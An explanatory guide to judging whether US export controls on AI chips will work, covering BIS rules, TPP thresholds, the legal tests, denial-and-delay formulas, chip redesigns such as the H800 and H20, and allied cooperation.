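# How to judge whether an AI export control will work before it is adopted

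## What an AI export control list covers and how a rule is made

An export control is a rule that forbids people to send certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad without a licence from their government. States first applied such rules to weapons and later to "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. In October 2022 the United States extended its dual-use controls to the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models, mainly targeting China. It has revised these chip controls repeatedly since.

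*AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) explains that the US Treasury Department runs financial sanctions, the State Department licenses weapons exports, and the Commerce Department licenses exports of commercial products with military potential. Commerce acts through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which also directs officials to consider how effective certain controls would be. BIS's rulebook is the Export Administration Regulations.

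### Which transactions need a licence

BIS can require licences only for items within its jurisdiction. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, that includes everything in the United States and every US-origin item, wherever it is. It also includes foreign goods whose controlled US content exceeds a set share of their value, usually 25 percent, and certain goods made abroad with US technology. Most goods within BIS's jurisdiction are exported without a licence.

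BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export as any shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States. It also covers the "deemed export", the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country. Letting a Chinese engineer read controlled design files in a California office is therefore an export. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions* for university staff, BIS treats the release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

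The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.2* (2014) defines a reexport as a shipment of a controlled item from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change in the item's user or use within one foreign country, as when a Malaysian data-centre company sells servers to the local subsidiary of a Chinese firm.

Each of these terms concerns an item or knowledge that changes location, hands or use, so renting time on a chip fits them badly. BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing capacity over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Under that interpretation, a Chinese company could rent computing power abroad that it could not buy at home, until a November 2026 rule required a licence for large rentals.

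How BIS reviews a license application matters as much as whether a license is required. Applicants should expect a refusal under a "presumption of denial", while the outcome is open under "case-by-case review". BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200 chip and comparable products from the first policy to the second for buyers in China and Macau. Among other conditions, the new policy requires a US laboratory test and caps shipments to China and Macau at half the volume the seller ships to US customers. Even with these conditions, the change was the largest loosening of the chip controls since they began. Someone who checked only the control list would have missed it, because the H200 stayed on the list.

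### Lists and catch-alls

A list-based control applies to the item. An exporter can compare a product's specifications with published thresholds to see whether it needs a licence. Competitors and customers can also read the thresholds and design a product that falls just under them.

A catch-all control depends on who the customer is or what the goods will be used for, and it can cover goods that are not on any control list. The best-known example is the Entity List. Exporters need a licence to supply the organisations on it with specified items, often any item under BIS's jurisdiction. *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (Friedman and O'Casey, 2024) reports that BIS added 140 names in one day in December 2024.

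Controls that name companies can miss related firms. *Where the Chips Fall*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that BIS had listed some affiliates of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms and chip company, while sister firms such as SwaySure went on operating with few or no restrictions. Controls based on purpose have a similar gap. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC linked a factory for older chips to one for advanced chips with an overhead track that carried silicon wafers between them, so a tool sold for the first could serve the second.

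In September 2025 BIS issued a rule to close the ownership gap by automatically extending listings to companies at least half owned by a listed one. It suspended the rule within six weeks, and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027.

The AI chip rules combine both methods. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send listed chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips are delivered to an office in another country. BIS (2026) repeated this requirement in guidance dated 31 May.

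### From design to data centre

An AI chip passes through many firms before anyone trains a model on it. Designers such as Nvidia and AMD lay out the circuits, using software from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. A foundry, usually Taiwan's TSMC, manufactures the chip with machines from a few toolmakers: ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States. Memory makers supply high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit close to the processor and feed it data. Packaging firms join the memory to the processor, server builders such as Dell and Supermicro assemble the result into machines, and cloud providers rent those machines out. A government can put a control at any of these stages. Stages with few sellers are attractive because they are easier to police, whereas a finished server can pass through any number of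 resellers. In HBM, for example, SK Hynix held 53 percent of the market in 2023, Samsung 38 percent and Micron 9 percent, according to CSIS.

### The entries that matter for AI

BIS publishes its thresholds in the Commerce Control List. In each entry's code, the first digit gives the category (3 for electronics, 4 for computers) and the letter gives the type: A for finished items, B for production equipment, D for software and E for technical knowledge.

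| Entry | What it covers | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | The most powerful AI chips | TPP of 4,800 or more; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a performance density of 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | The next tier of chips | TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 with a density from 1.6 to below 5.92; or TPP of 1,600 or more with a density from 3.2 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.c | High-bandwidth memory | More than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre |
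| 4A090 | Computers and assemblies that contain chips meeting 3A090.a or .b | The chip's own figures |
| 3B001, 3B002 | Equipment for making and testing chips | Separate technical descriptions for each type of tool |
| 3B993 | Tools useful for both older and advanced chips | Separate technical descriptions for each type of tool |

The chip and memory figures come from BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which reprinted entry 3A090 in full. BIS's 2026 rules changed destinations and licensing policy but not these thresholds. The entry excludes chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centres if their TPP is below 4,800, which keeps most gaming cards off the list. Other entries have a ".z" paragraph for products, such as encryption equipment, that contain a controlled chip.

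BIS describes chipmaking tools by what each type of machine can physically do, because no single score works for all of them. The first item under 3B001, as reproduced in Westcon-Comstor's *Annex A*, is equipment that can grow a layer of material other than silicon with a thickness uniform to within 2.5 percent. Assessing a tool control therefore means going through the machines type by type. For a time the list also had an entry, 4E091, for the weights of some AI models (the numbers a model learns in training), but BIS never enforced it and removed it in November 2026.

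### How to compute a chip's TPP

Total processing performance, or TPP, multiplies the number of operations a chip can do each second by the length of the numbers it works on:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion times per second the chip can, at its theoretical peak, multiply two numbers and add a third. The formula multiplies this by 2 because the industry usually counts that step as two operations. The operations figure on a datasheet already includes this doubling. Multiplying by bit length puts different number formats on one scale. In BIS's example, 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second and 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second both give a TPP of 4,800.

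Nvidia's H100 performs about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Multiplying 989.5 by the 16-bit length gives 15,832, which is 3.3 times the 4,800 threshold. The chip's 8-bit rate is twice as high, so multiplying it by 8 gives the same result. When a chip's formats give different results, BIS uses the highest. Datasheets often advertise a speed twice as high for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips zeros, but BIS counts only the dense figure.

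Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic silicon in square millimetres. The H100 has about 814 square millimetres, so its density is roughly 19.4. BIS wanted this second measure because a chipmaker could get around a limit on TPP alone by splitting a chip into smaller ones. If Nvidia cut the H100 into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, which is under 4,800, and a buyer could wire them back together. But each would still have a density of 19.4, so it would need a licence, as does any chip with a TPP above 1,600 and a density above 5.92.

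BIS arrived at this by trial and error. The 2022 version of the control combined processing power with the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept most of the computing power but slowed the links to below the limit of 600 gigabytes per second. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote the entry, dropping link speed and adding density. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned companies that if they redesigned a chip to get around the limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day," though the 2023 change had taken a year.

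TPP also leaves out how fast data reaches the processor, which often limits AI work more than arithmetic does. CSIS gives this as the reason HBM was added in December 2024. The January 2026 policy also takes memory bandwidth into account, allowing case-by-case review only for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H100 is well over the threshold for needing a licence, but it is still eligible for one because it has about three quarters of the maximum TPP and half of the maximum bandwidth.

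A threshold applies to each chip separately, but a developer cares about the combined performance of all its chips. CSIS faults the 2022 rule for underestimating what large numbers of weaker chips could do together. For an assessment, the useful measure is the combined total processing performance (TPP) of all the chips a buyer can expect to obtain.

### How a rule is made

The US government normally begins work on a control out of public view. BIS circulates a draft to the State, Defense and Energy Departments, and the White House budget office reviews rules that count as significant. BIS can also seek nonbinding advice from technical advisory committees, whose industry and government specialists can tell it which items a threshold would cover and whether foreign firms already sell them.

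The initiative for a rule may also come from outside BIS. BIS (2026) described its November 2026 rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The President made the H200 decision, announcing on 8 December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy the chip in return for a 25 percent payment to the United States, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). BIS published the rule carrying out that decision five weeks later.

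Most federal agencies must publish a proposed rule and take comments before they issue a binding one. Section 1762 of ECRA exempts BIS from these steps and from the usual delay before a rule takes effect. BIS often issues an interim final rule, which takes effect before BIS has taken comments on it. The November 2026 rule took effect on 19 November, the day it was published, and the comment period runs to 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The H200 policy was a final rule that took effect on publication, and BIS did not invite comments on it.

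The exemption also reduces how much analysis BIS must publish. Because BIS did not have to give notice of the H200 rule, it did not have to analyse the effects on small businesses, and it did not do so. BIS did estimate that the paperwork would increase by 100 applications a year and 28.3 hours of work, but that part of the rule does not estimate how much computing power Chinese buyers would gain.

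Haste also causes simple mistakes. In January 2025 BIS published a licence table with a row that applied to all of entry 3A090 "except 3A090.a", when BIS meant it to apply to 3A090.a. The correction took effect 26 days later.

An assessment that waits for the comment period is therefore too late to affect the first version of a rule. It may also be too late to affect the market. CSIS reports significant stockpiling in China around the 2022 controls, and amending a threshold does not recover chips that have already shipped. Officials need the estimate while the draft is still circulating between departments. Legislators and outside critics usually have to make their assessments even earlier, from an announcement or a rumour, before they can read a text.

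### Chronology, October 2022 to November 2026

- 7 October 2022: BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduces controls on AI chips and the computers that contain them.
- 17 October 2023: BIS releases three rules, on chips, chipmaking tools and Entity List additions, as the National Law Review reported that day.
- 6 September 2024: BIS's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) adds semiconductor and quantum items in line with partner countries' controls.
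- 2 December 2024: BIS adds high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools, and extends its reach over goods made abroad.
- 15 January 2025: BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, with wider chip controls and the entry for model weights.
- 16 January 2025: BIS publishes due diligence rules for foundries and chip packagers.
- April 2025: The government tells Nvidia that it needs a licence to sell its H20 chip to China.
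- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- August 2025: The administration agrees to license H20 sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue.
- 30 September 2025: BIS extends Entity List restrictions to affiliates, then suspends the rule in November.
- 15 January 2026: BIS opens case-by-case review for the H200 and comparable or weaker chips.
- 31 May 2026: BIS issues guidance on foreign offices of companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries.
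- 19 November 2026: BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) takes effect, covering large-scale remote access and chip exports to five more countries, and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

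## The legal test and the measure of success

ECRA does tell officials to consider whether a control will work, but only in a provision of limited reach. Section 1758 of the act, which appears in the US Code as 50 U.S.C. 4817, sets up a process in which several agencies identify "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. According to FindLaw's text of the section, the process must take into account:

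1. the development of these technologies in foreign countries;
2. the effect that export controls may have on their development in the United States;
3. the effectiveness of the controls in limiting their spread to foreign countries.

Congress did not specify how to weigh or measure these factors, and it set no minimum score. Officials may still adopt a control after considering all three and concluding that it will achieve little.

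The process of identifying a technology must also include a period for public notice and comment. This requirement doesn't apply to every rule BIS writes, and BIS can impose interim controls in the meantime. Once a technology is identified, the Secretary of State must propose it to the relevant multilateral regimes, the standing groups in which supplier countries agree on common control lists. If a regime has not added the technology within three years, the responsible agency may decide whether national security justifies continuing alone.

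One AI control has been through all of this. In January 2020 BIS began controlling software for training neural networks to analyse satellite and other geospatial imagery. The United States proposed the control to the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main regime for dual-use goods, but did not get consensus. The control expired in January 2023, according to BIS's *Emerging Technology Division*. The 46 other controls that BIS lists under section 1758 cover things like marine toxins, peptide synthesisers and chip-design software, but not AI chips. BIS seems to have based the chip rules on its broader powers, so the three-factor test was probably never a legal requirement for the controls that matter most for AI. The test is a sensible standard for critics to use, but Cremean overstates what the law requires by treating it as the legal test for any AI control.

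Other parts of ECRA apply more widely. The U.S. Code's *Authority of the President* requires the President to seek other governments' cooperation in imposing consistent controls. ECRA's statement of policy, also in the U.S. Code, states that multilateral controls are the most effective and that unilateral controls on widely available items are generally less effective. The policy is also to use controls only after fully considering their effect on the US economy.

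BIS's Emerging Technology Division says it assesses technologies identified under section 1758 for technical maturity, US leadership, supply chain and foreign availability, using intelligence and trade data. Foreign availability covers much of the statute's first factor, and US leadership bears on the second. Nothing on the division's list corresponds directly to the third factor, which is how far a control would limit the technology's spread.

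### Foreign availability under Part 768

ECRA separately requires the Commerce Department to have a process for judging whether foreign substitutes make a control ineffective. BIS already had one in Part 768 of its regulations. BIS's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria* sets four criteria, and an item must meet all of them.

| Criterion | What it means |
|---|---|
| Available in fact | The target country makes the item or can get it from a third country |
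| Non-US source | The supplier is outside US jurisdiction |
| Sufficient quantity | There is enough to defeat the control's purpose; for China, enough to meet its military needs |
| Comparable quality | The item has the characteristics on the control list and is alike in function, technological approach, performance, service life and anything else relevant to the control's purpose |

Part 768 still cites the Export Administration Act of 1979 as its authority, although the U.S. Code shows that Congress repealed nearly all of that act in 2018. But ECRA kept existing export regulations in effect until they are modified or revoked, and the eCFR's *Contents of foreign availability submissions* still displayed Part 768 on 16 July 2026. Part 768 is therefore in force, but it has had few updates. Its list of "controlled countries" still includes Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, and it refers some decisions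 to COCOM, a Cold War export control group that disbanded in 1994.

The larger problem is that Part 768 covers only items that BIS controls for "national security" reasons, one of several legal labels in the control list. The AI chip entry, 3A090, carries the labels "regional stability" and "anti-terrorism" instead, so a chip exporter cannot use Part 768 to demand an assessment. Some chipmaking tools carry the national security label, and for those a company or a technical advisory committee can submit evidence. The Secretary of Commerce has four months to answer a company's submission. If the Secretary finds foreign availability, BIS must lift the national security control unless the President overrides the finding. After an override, the President must negotiate with the supplier governments to end the availability.

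BIS has used the procedure on chipmaking equipment. In July 2014 SEMI, the toolmakers' trade association, told BIS that Chinese firms could already buy comparable Chinese-made plasma etching machines, which carve circuit patterns into wafers. BIS staff visited a Chinese manufacturer and a foundry that used a Chinese machine. In February 2015 BIS announced that the Chinese machines met all four criteria, and it proposed that Wassenaar drop its control (Federal Register, 2015). That May, it made the equipment eligible for a licence exception (BIS, 2015). BIS took nearly seven months to reach a finding on one type of machine, which had been on sale long enough for officials to inspect it. An assessor working on a draft rule has less time and often has to judge products that do not exist yet.

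The four criteria are still a good checklist for chips, but for China, Part 768 defines sufficient quantity by military need. The Chinese armed forces might need only a small fraction of the AI chips that China's commercial developers want, so a foreign supplier could meet the military's needs while the rest of the industry went short. The control would then be ineffective under Part 768, but a success to an official who wanted to slow China's whole AI industry.

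### What a court would enforce

Courts would enforce very little of this. The provision of the U.S. Code that lets BIS skip public comment also exempts it from the parts of the Administrative Procedure Act under which people ordinarily sue federal agencies. Challengers can still argue that BIS acted beyond its legal powers (*ultra vires*), but that argument rarely succeeds.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected two such claims in July 2022. In *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022), FedEx objected that BIS could penalise it for helping an illegal export without showing that the company knew of the violation. The court held that challengers must show that the agency plainly exceeded its powers and broke a statutory prohibition that is "clear and mandatory". Ordinary errors of law or fact are not enough.

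Eleven days later, the D.C. Circuit applied the same standard in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), a case brought by a spinning mill in Xinjiang that BIS had put on the Entity List over forced labour. The mill argued that the statute's clause on the list mentions threats such as weapons proliferation and terrorism but not human rights. The judges answered that another clause lets the Secretary take any other lawful action needed to carry out the act. They also gave the government extra deference because the case concerned foreign affairs and national security.

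A duty to "take into account" effectiveness would be hard to enforce under this standard. A plaintiff might have a case if the agencies identified a technology under section 1758 without a comment period, because the duty to provide one is specific. A plaintiff who argued that BIS had misjudged the evidence would almost certainly lose. A claim based on Part 768 would be even weaker, because the court in the *Changji* case doubted that an agency's breach of its own regulations can support an *ultra vires* claim.

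Cremean also expects the government to win, but she describes the law as more favorable to challengers than it is. She says the standard is "arbitrary and capricious" review, the ordinary test under the Administrative Procedure Act, and she counts the FedEx case as the only challenge to ECRA's application. In practice, pressure to assess a control has to come from Congress or inside the government.

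### Cremean's two conditions

Cremean argues in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* that officials should assess the effectiveness of every AI export control before adopting it. In her view, success depends mainly on whether the United States can secure other countries' cooperation, including in enforcement, and stop the target from finding another supply chain, stealing the technology or developing something comparable.

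She thinks the first condition can generally be met through agreements among groups of supplier countries. The second is harder to meet, especially for software, which people can copy and pass on. If either condition looks doubtful, she wants officials to assess how the control would affect US firms' market share. If an item is already widely available, she thinks the United States should drop the control and try to dominate the market.

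These are the right questions, and answering them is most of an assessment. But Cremean treats them as conditions that a control either meets or fails, and real controls meet them partly. Suppose that smuggling and domestic production replace half of the chips that a control blocks. The control fails her second condition, yet the target still has far fewer chips than it would have without the control. Whether that is worth the cost to US firms depends on how much the shortfall matters, which her conditions do not measure.

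Her best example of a narrow, justified control covers software for analysing geospatial imagery, the same kind of software that BIS controlled from 2020. The BIS control lapsed because other countries would not join. International cooperation may be harder to achieve than she suggests, even for a narrow control with an obvious military purpose.

Cremean also studies the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in January 2025 released r1, a language model that appeared to match leading US models. The company had bought Nvidia A100 chips before the 2022 controls and also had access to H800s and H100s. It said that its main obstacle was a lack of computing power caused by the controls. Cremean finds support for both sides, since the controls may need more time or may have pushed Chinese engineers to become more efficient. Without a stated goal for the controls, the case cannot show which side is right.

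### Effective at what?

BIS has described its aims broadly. In its October 2023 chip rule, it said that controlling the chips was critical to "preventing or limiting" the development of weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons and high-tech surveillance. A control could limit that development without preventing it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024), a Washington think tank, told BIS that the AI controls would benefit from a more explicit strategy.

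GAO, Congress's auditor, made the same complaint about supercomputer controls in 2000. Its report *Export Controls* found that the executive branch had not clearly stated which national security interests it was protecting by controlling computers at various performance levels.

A chip control can reasonably have one of three goals, and each needs its own test.

**Denial** means keeping the target's computing power below the amount that a specific use requires, so the assessor has to know that amount. If a weapons programme needs 1,000 chips, a 90 percent cut in the target's supply, from 500,000 chips to 50,000, would not stop it.

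**Delay** means the target reaches the capability later. The assessor needs to know how much later, and whether anyone will use the extra time. A two-year delay is valuable if a defence will be ready in eighteen months.

**Keeping a lead** means staying ahead of the target, so it depends on how fast both countries progress. If a control costs US firms so much revenue that their own progress slows, the lead can shrink even while the target is short of chips.

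All three also require a comparison with what would have happened without the control. Cremean gives an example from 2016, when export controls stopped Intel from supplying its Xeon processors for the Sunway TaihuLight supercomputer. China used processors of its own design, and the machine was the world's fastest for two years. Cremean concludes that the control accelerated Chinese innovation. That may be true, but China was already trying to become self-sufficient in chips, so the conclusion depends on when it would have built those processors if Intel had been free to sell.

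### Denial share and delay

The comparison can be put in numbers. Let C0 be the total computing power that the target would have on a given date without the control, and C1 the total it would have with the control. An assessor can measure both by adding up the TPP of all the chips. C1 has to include everything the target gets in spite of the control, whether from licensed sales, domestic factories, smugglers or rented data centres. The share of computing power that the control keeps from the target is then:

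denial share = 1 − C1/C0

To turn this into time, suppose that the target's computing power multiplies by g each year. Starting from C1, it catches up to C0 after t years, where C1 × gᵗ = C0. Solving for t gives:

delay = ln(C0/C1) / ln(g)

| Denial share | Delay if computing power doubles yearly | Delay if it quadruples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 year | 0.5 years |
| 75% | 2.0 years | 1.0 year |
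| 90% | 3.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 95% | 4.3 years | 2.2 years |

Denying the target half of its computing power delays it by only six months if that power is quadrupling every year. Raising the denial share from 90 to 95 percent adds as much delay as raising it from zero to 50, because both changes halve what the target has left. A small leak therefore shortens the delay more under a tight control than under a loose one.

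The formulas rest on several assumptions, and some of them are shaky.

The most important is that the target's computing power grows at the same rate with the control as without it. A control on chipmaking tools is meant to slow that growth, and if it works, the delay gets longer over time. The opposite can also happen. Call the growth factor without the control g0 and the factor with it g1. After t years of the control, the delay is:

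delay = [ln(C0/C1) + t × ln(g0/g1)] / ln(g1)

Suppose that a control halves the target's computing power at the start. If the target would have tripled its power each year but now only doubles it, the delay grows from one year to about 2.2 years after two years. If the control instead provokes a burst of investment, so that the target triples its power each year when it would otherwise have doubled it, the delay starts at about seven and a half months and disappears after roughly twenty months. From then on, the target has more computing power than it would have had without the control. The claim that controls "spur innovation" can be checked in this way, because it requires the target's growth to speed up and stay faster for long enough to make up the initial loss.

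C0 is also a guess, since nobody will observe it. If the target's power doubles every year, an estimate of C0 that is twice too high makes the calculated delay a year too long. An assessor should give a range for C0 and show how the calculated delay changes across it.

Chips already in the country also limit what a control can achieve. Suppose that the target's stock would have doubled over the next year without a control. Stopping every new chip would deny the target only half of the computing power it would otherwise have had at the end of that year, because it would keep the chips it already had. The delay formula cannot be used in this case, because a stock that does not grow never catches up and the formula divides by zero.

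Both formulas treat computing power as a single pool, but a government can give its military priority for scarce chips, leaving commercial developers to bear the whole shortage. TPP also does not measure everything that makes a chip useful, which has caused problems when BIS has had to choose a threshold.

### Where to set a threshold

The best-developed method for choosing a threshold comes from the 1990s, when the United States was trying to control supercomputers. Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart described it in *Building on the Basics* (1995), a Stanford study. According to Georgia Tech, the study became much of the basis for the policy changes President Clinton announced that October.

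A follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), states three premises that must hold for such a control to work. Some important national security problems must be impossible to solve, or to solve well, without high-performance computers. Some countries of concern must have the scientific and military ability to use the computers for such problems. And the computers must have features that make it possible to control them.

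These premises lead to a lower and an upper limit for the control threshold. The lower limit is the performance of the best machines that a government cannot keep from the target. These include machines the target can build for itself and machines so small, cheap and numerous that nobody can track them. A threshold below this limit burdens exporters without denying the target anything. The upper limit is the performance that the feared use requires, because a higher threshold would let the target legally buy what it needs.

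A useful threshold therefore has to lie between the two limits. If the uncontrollable machines are already powerful enough for the feared use, no threshold can prevent it. The limits also move. Ordinary computers get faster every year, which raises the lower limit, so a threshold that made sense when officials chose it can become pointless.

The method depends on clear definitions. When the government raised its supercomputer thresholds in July 1999, it said that machines at the old level had become so "widely available" that their export was "uncontrollable". GAO could not assess the decision because neither term was clearly defined or appeared in law or regulation. The upper limit was just as unclear, because the government had not said which interests it was protecting.

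The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* points out that a high-performance computer can be a single large machine or a cluster of easily available workstations or personal computers. A limit on each machine's performance does little if the buyer can connect many smaller ones, as AI developers do with chips.

AI chips also have a lower limit, since a threshold low enough to catch ordinary gaming cards would be very hard to enforce. Shops sell these cards to consumers in huge numbers, and CNAS considers the problem of distinguishing data-centre chips from consumer ones "to some extent intractable". BIS leaves most gaming cards off the list.

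### Chips redesigned to fit the limit

The October 2022 rule did not cover Nvidia's A800 and H800 because a chip had to exceed both of its thresholds, and Nvidia had reduced only the link speed. Measured by TPP, the denial share for a Chinese company that bought H800s instead of H100s was close to zero. The slower links made it harder to train a model across many chips, but DeepSeek, which had H800s, still produced a model close to the best American ones. In the supercomputer studies' terms, the threshold was above the upper limit, so the target could legally buy chips good enough for the use that BIS wanted to restrict.

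After BIS rewrote the test in October 2023, Nvidia designed the H20. It performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold for the second tier of controls. Its performance density of about 2.9 is also below the 3.2 at which a chip with that TPP would need a licence.

This time the redesign left Nvidia's customers with much less computing power. It takes about 6.7 H20s to match the TPP of one H100. If a Chinese buyer received the same number of chips either way, the denial share would be 85 percent, equivalent to a delay of about 2.7 years for a buyer whose computing power doubles yearly.

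The denial share is very different if C0 and C1 measure memory bandwidth. The H20 can move about 4,000 gigabytes of data a second between its memory and its processor, compared with about 3,350 for the H100. The denial share is then minus 19 percent, and the buyer is better off by that measure with the H20. Bandwidth often limits how fast a trained model can answer users, while training depends more on raw computing power. The 2023 threshold therefore restricted training much more than it restricted running finished models. Whether that was a failure depends on which of the two BIS most wanted to prevent.

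The government eventually controlled the H20 without changing the threshold, by telling Nvidia in April 2025 that it needed a licence. ECRA allows BIS to notify companies individually. Such a notice can quickly correct a badly placed limit, but it comes after the seller has designed the product and, in this case, came after many of the chips had shipped.

An assessor can look for this problem while a rule is still a draft. The first step is to work out the best chip a capable designer could make just below the proposed limits, assuming the designer will sacrifice whatever the limits measure and improve whatever they don't cover. The assessor then estimates how many of those chips the target could buy and what it could do with them together. For the 2022 rule, this exercise would have pointed to a chip very like the H800.

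### When the same capability needs less computing

Thresholds also become outdated because AI developers learn to get the same performance from fewer resources. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science fell 750-fold in less than eighteen months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents.

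For a control that aims to keep a particular capability out of reach, this lowers the upper limit on the threshold. A threshold safely below what the feared use needs today may be above it next year, even if chips do not improve. Better chips also raise the lower limit, so the range between the two limits narrows from both sides.

The delay formula can take account of this. Let a be the factor by which the computing power needed for a fixed capability falls each year. The target then approaches that capability through both more chips and better methods:

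delay in reaching the capability = ln(C0/C1) / ln(g × a)

With a denial share of 90 percent and computing power that doubles every year, the target reaches a given amount of computing power 3.3 years late. If the computing power needed for the capability also falls threefold each year, the target reaches the capability 1.3 years late. If it falls 13-fold each year, the delay is between eight and nine months.

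Epoch AI's figure measures the price of running models, which also falls when chips get cheaper or sellers cut their margins. The computing needed to train a model may fall at a different rate. The true value of a is probably lower than 13, so an assessor should try several values instead of putting Epoch AI's figure straight into the formula.

Cheaper AI does less harm to a control meant to keep a lead. American developers can use better methods too, and they have more chips. If both sides improve at the same rate, the ratio of their computing power stays the same. But the period in which the United States has a capability that its rival lacks gets shorter. A regulator who wants that time for a specific purpose, such as fixing software flaws before a rival's AI can exploit them, should compare the length of that period with the time the work will take.

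## Judging whether other supplier countries will join and enforce

A control keeps computing power from its target only if the target can't buy an equivalent product from another seller. If Dutch and Japanese firms may sell a machine that US firms may not, Chinese chipmakers will buy it from them. Trade specialists call such replacement sales backfill. After the US imposed controls in October 2022, a US official told Reuters that they would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us", as Gregory Allen and Isaac Goldston report in CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls* (2025).

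Allen and Goldston argue that a working control needs legal authority, the capacity to enforce it and the will to use both. An assessor can turn this into five questions about the other suppliers:

1. Which countries make the item, or something that could replace it?
2. Does each country's law allow the control?
3. What would its firms gain if it refused?
4. How long would it take to adopt the control?
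5. Does it have the staff and penalties to enforce it?

### Which countries have to agree

It is best to list suppliers separately for each type of machine. A chip factory needs lithography machines to print circuit patterns, etching machines to carve them and deposition machines to add layers. A factory that lacks a lithography machine can't make up for it with more etching machines.

This changes the odds a good deal. Suppose three countries make the same type of machine and each has an 80 percent chance of joining a control. The chance that all three join is 0.8³, or about 51 percent, and a single holdout may be able to supply the target. Now suppose the factory needs three types of machine, and for each type there is a 50 percent chance that every supplier joins. The chance that at least one type becomes unavailable is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88 percent. Officials therefore do better to look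 for one essential machine with very few makers than to seek agreement on everything in the factory. (Both sums assume that governments decide independently, which is only roughly true. A Japanese minister is more likely to act if the Dutch already have.)

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns, so the United States needed only the Dutch government's agreement to keep them out of China. ASML and Japanese firms both make the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, so a control on those also needs Japan's agreement.

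Suppliers of important parts belong on the list too. ASML's EUV machines use optical components from the German company Carl Zeiss. In March 2024 Bloomberg reported that US officials had asked Germany to block shipments of such components to China and that the German government was reluctant.

### What their laws allow

Most of the relevant governments can put chipmaking tools on a national control list, but few can do much more. The table is based on CSIS, with Taiwan's position updated to June 2025.

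| Government | Can it control items on its own initiative? | Can it restrict named companies? | Does it single out China? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Yes, on public security or human rights grounds under EU law | Only through sanctions | No |
| Germany | Yes, through a national list | Only through sanctions | No |
| Japan | Yes, under a 1949 trade law | Yes, for weapons of mass destruction and some military uses | No |
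| South Korea | Probably, since an August 2024 amendment | Yes, but its list follows UN sanctions | No |
| Taiwan | Yes | Yes, and it has listed Huawei and SMIC | Partly, for 12 categories of chipmaking equipment |

The European Union has little power to enforce export controls itself. It can make member states require licences for exports of an item, but a national government may approve every application. The EU does not process applications, investigate exporters or prosecute them. But its common control list became more useful in September 2025, when the European Commission added semiconductor and quantum items that Russia had kept off the international lists.

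South Korea shows why an assessor should read the statute. Until August 2024, its Foreign Trade Act let the government control only items that the international regimes had agreed on. An amendment then added items covered by "equivalent multilateral export control cooperation", which could include a deal among a few suppliers. By March 2025, South Korea had not used this power to match the Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking tools.

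None of these governments has a real equivalent of the US foreign direct product rule (FDPR), which covers goods made abroad with US technology. Their firms may therefore be able to avoid a control by moving production abroad. In 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences to ship certain chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. A World Bank analysis found that Japanese firms made the chemicals at their South Korean subsidiaries instead.

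Allied controls on services also have a gap. In October 2022 BIS told US citizens and companies that they needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China, reasoning that such work could contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Allied governments have similar powers over services connected with such weapons, but they don't accept that those powers cover advanced chip production, so a Dutch or Japanese engineer could continue work that an American couldn't do without a licence.

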